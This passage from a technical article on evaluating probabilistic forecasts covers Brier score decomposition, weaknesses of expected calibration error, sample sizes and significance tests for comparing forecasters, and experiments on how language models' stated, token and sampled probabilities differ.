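Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows the same split more simply by replacing each stated probability with the observed rate in its group, so that 99% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 60%. The last forecaster's score falls from 0.263 to 0.200, and that 0.063 improvement is the calibration term. The corrected forecasts beat the constant 70% forecast by 0.01, which is the resolution. The same subtraction works for other scores, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition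 of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score splits into terms of this kind. The last forecaster's log loss is 0.957, 0.370 of which comes from miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. On events that happen 10% of the time, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09, so a low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. Skill scores adjust for this by measuring the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. They are generally not proper, but Murphy showed that for the Brier score, the gain from reporting dishonest probabilities becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

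### Why a small calibration error is not enough

Expected calibration error also compares stated probabilities with observed rates, but it averages the absolute gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |observed rate in bin k − average stated probability in bin k|,

where n_k is the number of forecasts in bin k and N is the total. For the forecaster that said 99% or 90%, it is 0.245. ECE has no resolution term, and this makes it easy to achieve a good value without knowing anything. A forecaster that gives each of the 48 World Cup teams a 1-in-48 chance of winning has an ECE of exactly zero whichever team wins, because exactly one of its 48 forecasts comes true.

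ECE can also reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the favourites in two unrelated matches have chances of 80% and 60%. If it reports those probabilities, each forecast has its own bin, in which the observed rate can only be 0% or 100%. The expected gaps are 0.32 and 0.48, so the expected ECE is 0.40. If it reports 70% for both, they share a bin. Both favourites win with probability 48%, one wins with probability 44% and neither wins with probability 8%. The respective gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, so the expected ECE is 0.288. This is lower, and therefore better, than the honest report's score, so ECE is not a proper scoring rule. With many such matches, both ways of reporting would approach an ECE of zero, so the honest forecasts would still score no better than forecasts of 70% for every match, which hide which favourites the forecaster thinks are more likely to win.

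A forecaster could even improve its ECE by deliberately giving false probabilities. Suppose it gave 70% to ten events and all ten happened, and it is now sure that four other events will not happen. Honest forecasts of 0% would leave its ECE at 0.214, but giving all four 70% would lower it to 0.014, because 10 of the 14 events in the bin would have happened. Under the Brier score, each of those four false forecasts would receive a penalty of 0.49.

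Binning can also hide miscalibration, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. If events given a 62% probability happen 78% of the time, and equally many events given 78% happen 62% of the time, a bin from 60% to 80% shows no error.

The difference between calibration and overall quality also appears in real forecasts. Yang and colleagues run Prophet Arena, a test in which language models forecast events from a prediction market. On 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025, the market's prices had an ECE of 0.069 and a Brier score of 0.187. Meta's Llama-4-Scout had a smaller ECE of 0.060 but a clearly worse Brier score of 0.219. All five models in the main comparison had a smaller ECE than the market, but only GPT-5 had a better Brier score, at 0.184, and that difference was within the margin of error.

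Yang and colleagues still consider ECE worth reporting because people who want to limit their risk need probabilities they can take at face value, and may be better served by a well-calibrated forecaster with a worse Brier score. That is a good reason to measure calibration, but not to rank forecasters by ECE alone.

### Reporting the parts beside the total

Strictly proper scores also have a weakness, because a single average mixes calibration with knowledge. Suppose another forecaster divides the same 100 matches into 50 where the favourite wins 90% of the time and 50 where it wins half the time. Its forecasts for the two groups, 73% and 67%, are too close to the overall win rate of 70%. Its resolution is 0.04 and its calibration term is 0.029, so its Brier score is 0.199. The forecaster that said 80% or 60% scored almost the same, 0.200, although it was better calibrated and knew less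 about which favourites would win.

The distinction matters because, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, a statistical correction can fix poor calibration afterwards but cannot add resolution. Correcting the timid forecaster's probabilities would lower its score to 0.170, while the other forecaster would gain nothing from correction. But someone who has to use the probabilities uncorrected has little reason to prefer either forecaster.

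A good total score doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that a model trained to optimise a proper score can remain miscalibrated, because a gain in information may outweigh the loss in calibration.

The calibration and resolution terms should supplement the total score, not replace it. Calculating the terms usually requires grouping forecasts into bins, which the total does not need. Siegert notes that when forecasts within a bin differ, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the original Brier score, although calculating them as differences between scores avoids the mismatch. The terms are also harder to estimate than the total. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual calculation overstates how good a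 forecaster's score could be after correction.

*Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) examines a different difficulty with mixed sets of questions, using a tournament with hundreds of questions on elections, conflicts, markets and disease. The parts of the Brier score depend on which answer counts as "yes", and for such questions that choice is often arbitrary. Suppose half of the 100 football questions are reworded as "Will the favourite fail to win?" The forecaster that gives every favourite 70% now gives "yes" a probability of 70% on half of the questions and 30% on the rest. If favourites win 70% of the matches in each half, its resolution rises from 0 to 0.04 and the uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.25. Its Brier score stays at 0.21, and its forecasts contain no new information about the matches. Merkle and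 Hartman suggest calculating the parts under many ways of matching up the answers and averaging the results.

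## How many questions a comparison needs

The worse of two forecasters can get the better score by luck, especially when there are few questions. An evaluator can calculate in advance how many questions are needed to detect a real difference reliably. Detecting a small difference between good forecasters usually takes hundreds or thousands of questions.

### Two forecasters with the same picks

Suppose that forecasters A and B answer the same yes/no questions and that every event has a 65% chance of happening. A says 65% each time and B says 75%. Both pick "yes" on every question, so accuracy can never separate them. Their Brier scores do differ:

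| | Event happens (65%) | Event does not happen (35%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which says 65% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.2275 |
| B, which says 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.2375 |
| B minus A | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.01 |

The last row shows the paired difference, which is how far apart two forecasters' scores are on the same question. B scores better on most questions because most of the events happen, but when an event doesn't happen, B's score is worse by a larger margin. On average, B's score is worse by 0.01, the square of its 10-point error.

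The paired difference varies far more than that from question to question. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a design for a forecasting contest between AI systems, shows that the difference has variance 4q(1 − q)(b − p)², where q is the chance of the event and b and p are the two forecasts. Here the variance is 0.0091, so the standard deviation is 0.0954.

Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.0954/√n, which is the typical size of the luck in it. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because equally good forecasters would differ by that much only 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing this test, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. The evaluator therefore needs

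n = (2.80 × 0.0954 / 0.01)² ≈ 714

independent questions. With only 100, the chance of a significant result would be about 18%, and B would have the better score about 12% of the time. B comes out ahead whenever more than 70% of the events happen, because the observed rate is then closer to 75% than to 65%.

Halving B's error quadruples the number of questions needed. If B's answer were 85%, about 179 questions would be enough, but if it were 70%, the evaluator would need about 2,857.

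These figures apply when both forecasters answer the same questions. If A and B answered different sets, the luck in the two sets would not cancel, and each forecaster would need to answer about 6,070 questions. A single forecaster's average score is very imprecise. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a group of ten experts had an average Brier score of 0.157 on 157 questions, with a standard error of 0.019, nearly twice the difference between A and B.

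A is also unrealistically good, because it always states the true probability. When both forecasters make errors, they can differ widely on individual questions while their average scores stay close. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that an AI system's forecasts typically differ from the market price by 15 points. They calculate that it takes 348 forecasts to detect an average advantage of 0.02, 1,392 to detect 0.01 and 5,567 to detect 0.005, with events at 50% and a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement over the market.

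They also simulated 350 forecasts from each of several artificial forecasters. Three of these beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none did so significantly. Their advice to collect at least 350 forecasts before claiming an advantage below 0.02 looks too lenient, since their own formula requires about 1,400 for an advantage of 0.01.

*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by a staff member at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave similar results for log loss. It compared a perfect forecaster with noisier copies of itself. One copy was off by 6.5 points on average and still beat the perfect forecaster about 24% of the time over 50 questions. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large gap in skill, fewer than half of the paired tests were significant. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good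 forecaster from a great one.

### Questions that share a cause

The 714 questions have to be independent. Questions about the same election or tournament usually are not, because one surprise can decide several of them. The standard correction is to multiply the number of questions by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between the score differences on two questions in the same group. For groups of eight with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.4, so the evaluator needs about 1,714 questions instead of 714.

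If the evaluator collected only 714 questions in such groups, their effective number would be about 298, and the power would fall from 80% to about 44%. Ignoring the groups when testing for significance would also make equally good forecasters appear significantly different about 21% of the time instead of 5%.

The correlation that matters here is between score differences, which can be very different from the correlation between outcomes. If B's forecasts are 10 points too high on all eight questions in a group, a surprise that stops several of the events will hurt B on each of them. If B is too high on four and too low on the other four, the same surprise will hurt it on some questions and help it on others. For this reason, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates the design effect from paired differences. It compares neighbouring models in the top ten on a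 test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. In almost every resampling of the subjects, five or six of the nine comparisons remained unresolved.

The correlation varies widely from one set of questions to another. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, software generated about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation among questions from the same rule was about 0.9 and the design effect was about 40, so the test gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 between versions of the same mathematics problem, but about 0.03 between programming tasks from the same software project.

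These tests score answers as right or wrong, so their correlations don't apply to forecasts, but Qiu's procedure does. He estimated the correlation from earlier results and used it to predict how much precision a new evaluation would lose if it drew its questions from fewer sources. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the typical loss to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. An evaluator planning a forecasting comparison could do the same with the score differences from an earlier comparison.

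### Similar forecasters and repeated runs

Correlation between forecasters, unlike correlation between outcomes, makes a paired comparison more precise, because two models that give similar probabilities have similar luck on each question. It doesn't make the comparison easier, because the difference to be detected usually shrinks faster than the noise. This is why the required number of questions rose from 714 to 2,857 when B moved from 75% to 70%.

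Adding models that make similar errors also provides little extra evidence about AI forecasting in general. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of errors that models share, tested three language models on 568 resolved questions from Metaculus. This produced 1,704 forecasts, but they were scored against only 568 outcomes. If all three models get the same questions wrong, luck affects their combined average score almost as much as it affects the score of one model.

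Running a model on the same question repeatedly adds no new outcomes. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions ten times each and treats the 1,000 scores as independent. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the reported standard error will be too small by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that accounting for repeated answers can make standard errors more than three times as large as the usual ones. Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

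Averaging repeated runs does reduce the randomness in a model's answers, but it also means scoring something other than the single reply that most users see. If a model's stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this noise adds 0.01 to its expected Brier score, as much as the gap between A and B. Averaging five runs cuts the addition to 0.002. The average is therefore a better forecaster than a single reply, and an evaluator needs to say which one was scored.

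### Why presidential elections take so long to judge

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, asked how many elections it would take before the better of two forecasters had a 95% chance of having the better record. They assumed that the forecasters' skill never changed and that each election was independent of the last, which favoured a low number.

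The first comparison counted correct picks. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had named the winner in three of the previous four elections. A forecaster with that 75% accuracy would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of beating a pundit who guesses at random. One that is right 55% of the time would need 2,236 years.

They then compared probability forecasts, assuming the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning. A forecast of 89% would need 28 years to have a 95% chance of leading a forecast of 50% on the Brier score, and 2,588 years to have the same chance of leading a forecast of 85%. A statistically significant lead would take longer. By the formula used for A and B, separating 89% from 85% would take about 1,920 elections, or nearly 7,700 years.

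Each election also produces results in 50 states and the District of Columbia, which might seem to solve the problem. For N states and T elections, Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy as

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single state and ρ is the correlation between states in the same election. This is the design effect in another form. More states shrink only the first term, so at a correlation of 0.2, ten elections can never be worth more than 50 independent results.

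The researchers tested how much scoring individual states helps by simulating elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, which made that model the perfect forecaster by construction. Using state-level Brier scores, they needed 21 elections (84 years) to distinguish it from *The Economist*'s forecast and 14 elections (56 years) to distinguish it from FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. Using the squared error of the national electoral vote, they needed 302 elections to distinguish it from *The Economist*'s forecast.

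The state results therefore make the wait much shorter, but mainly for judging state forecasts. A forecaster can do better across the states on average and still do worse on the national result, which depends heavily on a few close states with many electoral votes. Vote shares carry more information than the names of winners, but they too have so far done little to show which forecasts are better. From 2008 to 2020, forecasts from polls missed the two-party vote share by an average of 0.9 points, and forecasts from economic and political conditions missed it by 1.0.

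Questions that resolve weekly do not require such a long wait, but the elections are still a warning for anyone who asks a model hundreds of questions about a single event.

### Picks count only where forecasters disagree

A question helps show which of two forecasters is better only if exactly one of them gets it right. This rules out questions where they make the same pick, since they are then both right or both wrong, and questions where they make different picks that are both wrong.

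If the forecasters are equally good, each question on which they disagree is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose they disagree on eight questions, and one forecaster is right on seven of them. The chance of at least seven heads in eight tosses is 9/256, and doubling it to allow for a split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.07. This is not significant at the 5% level, whether the forecasters answered 20 questions or 2,000. Statisticians call this calculation the exact McNemar test, and *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses it to compare models on the same items.

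Even a 5 to 0 split is not significant with five disagreements, and with 20 the split has to be at least 15 to 5. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) excludes 828 of its 1,758 main comparisons as too weak to test because they have fewer than 20 disagreements.

If the better forecaster wins 70% of the disagreements, an evaluator needs about 50 of them for 80% power. If two models disagreed on 8% of football matches and exactly one of them was right each time, collecting 50 disagreements would take more than 600 matches.

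### Calibration is harder to measure

Twenty forecasts at 60% give an observed rate with a standard error of 11 percentage points. Even if 60% is exactly right, anywhere from 8 to 16 of the 20 events could easily happen, an observed rate of 40% to 80%.

Showing that B's 75% is wrong would take only about 156 forecasts, fewer than the 714 needed to show that A scores better. The number is this low because B gives the same probability every time. If a forecaster used six different probabilities, an evaluator would need a similar number of forecasts at each, or around 1,000 in total, before they could expect to find a 10-point error at any one of them. Detecting a single overall pattern, such as general overconfidence, takes fewer.

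Chance also always pushes expected calibration error (ECE) upwards. The observed rate in a bin almost never equals the stated probability, and a gap in either direction adds to ECE. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the expected gap in a bin of n forecasts at probability p is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 104 forecasts spread evenly over six bins between 20% and 80%, that forecaster's expected ECE is about 0.09. If the six bins cover the whole range from 0% to 100%, it is about 0.08, because outcomes vary less when probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

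This noise floor falls as forecasts accumulate and rises with the number of bins. For forecasts between 20% and 80%, it is approximately:

| Forecasts | Expected ECE with 6 bins | Expected ECE with 12 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 104 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster could therefore easily have scored between 0.068 and 0.116, the range that Ding and colleagues found for four chatbots over the 104 World Cup matches. The floor is higher in smaller samples, and *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a floor of 0.20 for a group of 25 items.

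Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues proved in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) that the noise floor never disappears, however many forecasts there are, if the bins narrow so quickly that the number of forecasts in each stays limited. Wide bins, however, let errors cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size.

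*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a rule for the largest usable number of bins when each forecast is a full distribution for a quantity. The evaluator finds the quantile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell, then tests whether these quantiles are evenly spread. In Kipnis's example, 5,000 forecasts allow up to 303 bins. The limit grows with the square of the sample size, so 1,000 forecasts would allow about 12.

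Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend avoiding bins. Their method sorts the forecasts by probability, keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and forecasts, divides it by the number of forecasts, and measures how far the result strays from zero. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but chance still affects the measurement. For the 104 forecasts above, the range of the scaled running total would average about 0.07 even under perfect calibration.

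Differences in calibration between models are also hard to detect. *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that a knowledge test with 14,042 questions can detect differences as small as 0.006 in accuracy but only 0.028 in ECE. It recommends reporting the smallest detectable difference and treating smaller gaps as ties. The ECE figure comes from a worst-case bound, so some comparisons will be easier. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In eight of nine settings, fewer than 200 labelled examples were enough on average to show that the base model had the lower ECE. The results are compatible if the gaps in the second study were large, but an evaluator comparing two leading chatbots has no reason to expect such a large gap.

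### Choosing a test

The basic method for a comparison like the one between A and B is a paired t-test, which divides the average score difference by its standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out paired and clustered standard errors for evaluations of language models, and later studies have applied the same ideas to forecasts. For example, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares the Brier scores of each pair of models, using only the questions that both answered.

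The t-test assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve, which may be badly wrong when there are few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on simulated right/wrong answers with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the usual interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

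Something similar can happen with Brier scores. Suppose that 20 events each have a 90% chance, and that one forecaster says 90% and another says 99%. If all 20 events happen, which has a 12% chance, the overconfident forecaster does better by exactly 0.0099 on every question. Because the differences do not vary, the t-test shows no uncertainty in that forecaster's lead.

Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, were also too narrow in small samples. They favour Bayesian intervals, particularly for paired or clustered questions. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which gave that method an advantage. When they changed the distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual intervals.

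When questions share a cause, an evaluator can resample whole events instead of single questions. The evaluator draws events at random with replacement, each with all its questions, calculates the average score difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages gives the interval. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) did this with nine families of questions, keeping each family's translations and repeated runs together and comparing the forecasters on the same draws.

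Nine groups may be too few for resampling whole groups. In Qiu's experiments, this method's 95% intervals contained the truth 85% of the time with ten mathematics templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project, the intervals never contained the truth, because there was nothing to resample. Widening the ordinary interval by a design effect estimated from other data raised coverage to 93–98% for simple accuracy. A forecasting study of one tournament has the same problem as the study with one project if its results are meant to apply to other tournaments.

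Seven models make 21 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level creates 21 chances of a false positive. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) compared models in six pairs. The smallest p-value was 0.012, which would have been significant in a single test but was above the Holm threshold of 0.0083, so none of the six differences was significant after correction.

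The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Holm's because it limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant, while Holm's limits the chance of even one false finding. In a separate set of 90 tests in the same study, 17 results passed Benjamini–Hochberg and five passed Holm. Corrections also raise the number of questions required. If A and B were one of 21 pairs and had to meet Holm's strictest threshold, comparing them would take about 1,370 questions instead of 714.

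An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at a number of questions chosen in advance. An evaluator who checks a leaderboard after every question and stops at the first significant difference will too often report a difference that isn't real. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) develops confidence sequences for this situation. With 95% probability, a confidence sequence contains the true average score difference at every moment from the first question to the last, so the evaluator can check as often as they like. In a simulation with 10,000 rounds, the chance that an ordinary interval had missed the true difference at least once rose far above 5% and kept growing, while the paper's main method never missed it.

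They also provide a running measure of evidence called an e-process. It starts at 1, and if the first forecaster is no better than the second on average, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Neither method requires the forecasters' relative skill to stay constant, whereas the older Diebold–Mariano test assumes stable conditions and a sample size fixed in advance.

Choe and Ramdas applied their methods to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's probabilities with those implied by betting odds. The odds had the better Brier score, by about 0.0006 to 0.0027, and the e-process reached 2,979. It took about 10,000 games for the confidence sequence to show clearly that the odds were better.

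Being able to check the results at any time makes the intervals wider. In one simple version with a known variance, the interval is about one and a half times as wide as the ordinary one, even at the sample size that suits it best. The main results also require a score with a limited range, such as the Brier score, so log loss needs an adjustment. They assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast, which is true of baseball games on successive days but not of hundreds of questions open at once. Choe and Ramdas offer more conservative tests for overlapping forecasts, but describe a confidence sequence for such forecasts as an unsolved problem.

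## Experiments on how the question is put

A language model's probabilities depend partly on how someone asks for them. Several experiments have varied only the form of the request, with the same models and questions, or have compared different ways of getting a probability from the same model.

### Scoreline first or probabilities first

Schröder and colleagues compared two prompts in their study of the 2026 World Cup. With one prompt, the model had to choose the most likely score first and then give probabilities consistent with it. With the other, it had to estimate the probabilities and the average number of goals first, and then derive the score. Seven models forecast each of the 104 matches using both prompts, with and without web search, at three times (before that stage of the tournament began, and about 24 hours and 2 hours before kickoff), for a total of 8,736 forecasts.

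The order made almost no difference to the quality of the probabilities. The mean difference in Brier score, score-first minus probability-first, was −0.0008, with a 95% interval from −0.0044 to 0.0029, so an effect as large as 0.01 in either direction is unlikely. Web search improved the Brier score by 0.023. Log loss, accuracy and the share of exact scores did not differ significantly between the two orders either. Web search helped slightly more with probability-first prompts than with score-first prompts, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

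The order did change the scorelines. Probability-first prompts produced 3.98 percentage points more drawn scorelines, nearly all of them 1–1, while the average probability of a draw fell by 0.21 points. Anyone who read only the scorelines would have thought these prompts raised the models' probability of a draw.

A simple model of goals offers a possible explanation. Suppose two teams score independently, averaging 1.5 and 1.1 goals, and each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The first team then wins with probability 46%, draws with 26% and loses with 28%, but the most likely score is 1–1, at 12%, just ahead of 1–0 at 11%. A language model that derives the score from average goals will often arrive at 1–1, whereas one that starts with a score may give 1–0 or 2–1 to match a forecast that the first team will win. The experiment did not test this explanation,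 but another finding is consistent with it. Without web search, the score matched the most probable result in 69.0% of score-first forecasts and 62.4% of probability-first ones.

Both versions ended with a full set of probabilities, so the experiment shows only that their order matters little, not that a scoreline alone is enough. Someone given only scorelines would have to make up the probabilities. Treating each predicted result as certain gives a Brier score of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 0.74 at 63% accuracy. That is worse than the 0.667 from giving each result a probability of one third, and much worse than the 0.51 to 0.55 from the seven models' stated probabilities.

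The experiment may also have been a weak test of order. Both prompts asked for calibrated probabilities, warned against overstating certainty, and gave a reply template that listed the probabilities before the score. A model that followed the template wrote its probabilities first even if the prompt told it to choose the score first, so that instruction could affect only the reasoning before the reply. A stronger test would ask for the score in one message and the probabilities in the next.

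### Stated, token and sampled probabilities

Instead of asking for a probability, an evaluator can calculate one from the model's output tokens or count its answers over repeated runs. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) sets out the calculations for questions with fixed options. Just before it answers, the model gives each option k a raw score z_k, called a logit. The token probability of that option is

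p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j),

where the sum runs over the valid options. The sampled probability is the share of runs in which the model chose option k.

Early comparisons of these methods disagreed. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than conditional probabilities estimated by sampling. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers worked better than stated confidence. Kim and Kang (2026) cite both results in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* and show that such comparisons are fragile partly because the token probability of an answer depends on the text before it.

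Kim and Kang asked five small open models questions from four factual question sets, which gave 20 combinations of model and question set. Each reply contained an answer and a stated probability that it was right. Kim and Kang kept the replies fixed and calculated the token probability of the same answer after different texts. This probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability.

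| | Stated probability | Token probability after the bare question | Token probability after the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Token probabilities had almost the same average calibration error after the bare question as after the original prompt, but they were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original prompt. Changing the text reversed whether stated or token probabilities were better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations. Token probabilities were worse than stated ones at ranking answers after the bare question, but better after the original prompt.

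When the models chose from lettered options instead of writing a free answer, the text mattered much less and never changed which method ranked answers better. The problem may therefore be smaller for forecasts with named outcomes, such as a win, draw or loss.

The language of the question can matter too. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an expected calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal.

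These studies used factual questions, so they do not settle which method is best for forecasts. Token probabilities and stated probabilities also mean different things. If the prompt asks who is most likely to win, a token probability of 95% for "France" means that the model is 95% likely to write "France", not that it gives France a 95% chance of winning. Only a stated probability directly expresses the model's estimate of France's chances. Stated probabilities are also what people see, so *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) asks evaluators to say which kind of confidence they have tested.

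### Why repeating a question does not recover the distribution

Counting a model's picks over repeated runs does not reveal its probabilities, because the best answer each time is the most likely winner. An evaluator could instead ask for a random draw. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can do this. They told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was using the instruction, but only to pick the more likely option. With a 50/30/20 split over three options, it chose the first in 98% of runs.

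Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, does not solve this. The temperature T divides the logits, so two options whose logits differ by d have odds of e^(d/T) to 1. For some of the targets, d was about 14. The odds in favour of the top answer were about 1.2 million to 1 at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to 1 at 2, the highest setting available. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of 14 / ln(7/3), or about 16.5. More runs do not help either, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

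The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot makes the problem worse. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the tuned version was further from the target distributions than the untuned one. Zhang and colleagues proposed a cause in their 2025 work on a method called Verbalized Sampling. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer familiar text, which teaches models to give the most typical answer. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one of the three tuned models was reportedly not trained on this kind of human feedback.

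Verbalized Sampling avoids repeated runs by asking for several answers in one reply, each with a probability. A user could ask for five possible champions and get "France 18%, Spain 16%" and so on. Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted more varied output, and their evidence on calibration is of limited use for forecasting. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that they compared the stated probabilities of answers such as state and country names with how often each answer appears in a body of text, not with how often predicted events happen.

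Jang and colleagues tested the same idea on 100 US opinion-poll questions, each with five possible answers. They compared two ways of estimating how the public had responded. In the first, they made 100 calls per question, each describing a different imaginary respondent, and counted the answers. In the second, they asked once for the whole distribution of answers. They measured the error as the share of responses that would have to move to another answer to match the poll. The error was 46% for the repeated calls and 22% for the single request. Even on the 25 questions where the single request did worst, its error was 34%, against 49% for the repeated calls.

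Part of the reason is that the model seldom varied its answer. When the researchers gave it the same question and respondent 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Varying the wording and the order of the options between calls reduced the error from 46% to 36%, which was still worse than asking once.

We can infer little from the 22% about how accurate a stated forecast would be, because it concerns a poll rather than a forecast. Repeated runs fail more generally, since they fail even when the prompt supplies the right probabilities.

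Researchers have found ways to make the draws more accurate. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reports that having four models accept or reject proposed coin flips reduced the bias in their simulated flips, while rewording the prompt did not reliably remove it. This method requires the target probabilities in advance, so it cannot uncover an unknown forecast. *Sample What You Say* (2026) instead trains models to draw from the distributions they state. If that training works perfectly, hundreds of runs will reproduce the distribution the model could have stated in one reply.

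### Ranges and distributions for quantities

A model can estimate a quantity by giving a range and the chance that the range contains the answer. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for ranges on estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models answered in powers of ten, so 13 stood for 10¹³. On average, their 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time.

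Asking for more certainty hardly helped. The results for GPT-4o mini show this, along with the results of calculating the range from token probabilities:

| Requested coverage | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the token method, the researchers asked for a single whole number and looked up the probabilities of the most likely replies. Starting with the most probable number, they added more until their combined probability exceeded the requested level, then used the range spanning those numbers as the interval. They could do this only for GPT-4o mini, because the providers of the other commercial models did not reveal enough token probabilities. The method's interval score, which also penalizes width, was better at the 95% and 99% levels but worse at 90%.

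GPT-4o mini's misses were also large. At the 99% level, the interval score adds 200 points for each power of ten between the range and the true answer. The model had an average score of 238 and missed on 36% of questions, which implies that its misses averaged about three powers of ten, although a few extreme questions may account for much of this.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution. If that part holds about 65% of the probability, coverage will stay near 65% whatever confidence level the user requests. This explanation fits the flat results, but the researchers assume it and do not test it separately.

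Whatever the cause, an evaluator can correct the ranges with conformal prediction. Using questions with known answers, the evaluator measures how far each answer fell outside the stated range, counting the distance as negative if it fell inside. The evaluator then calculates how much widening would have captured 99% of the answers and extends both ends of every new range by that amount. This brought all the main models close to the requested coverage and cut GPT-4o mini's interval score at the 99% level from 238 to 109. The method works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, which is hard to guarantee for unusual events. The models in this study were small ones from 2024 and 2025, so the 65% coverage figure may not apply to the best current models.

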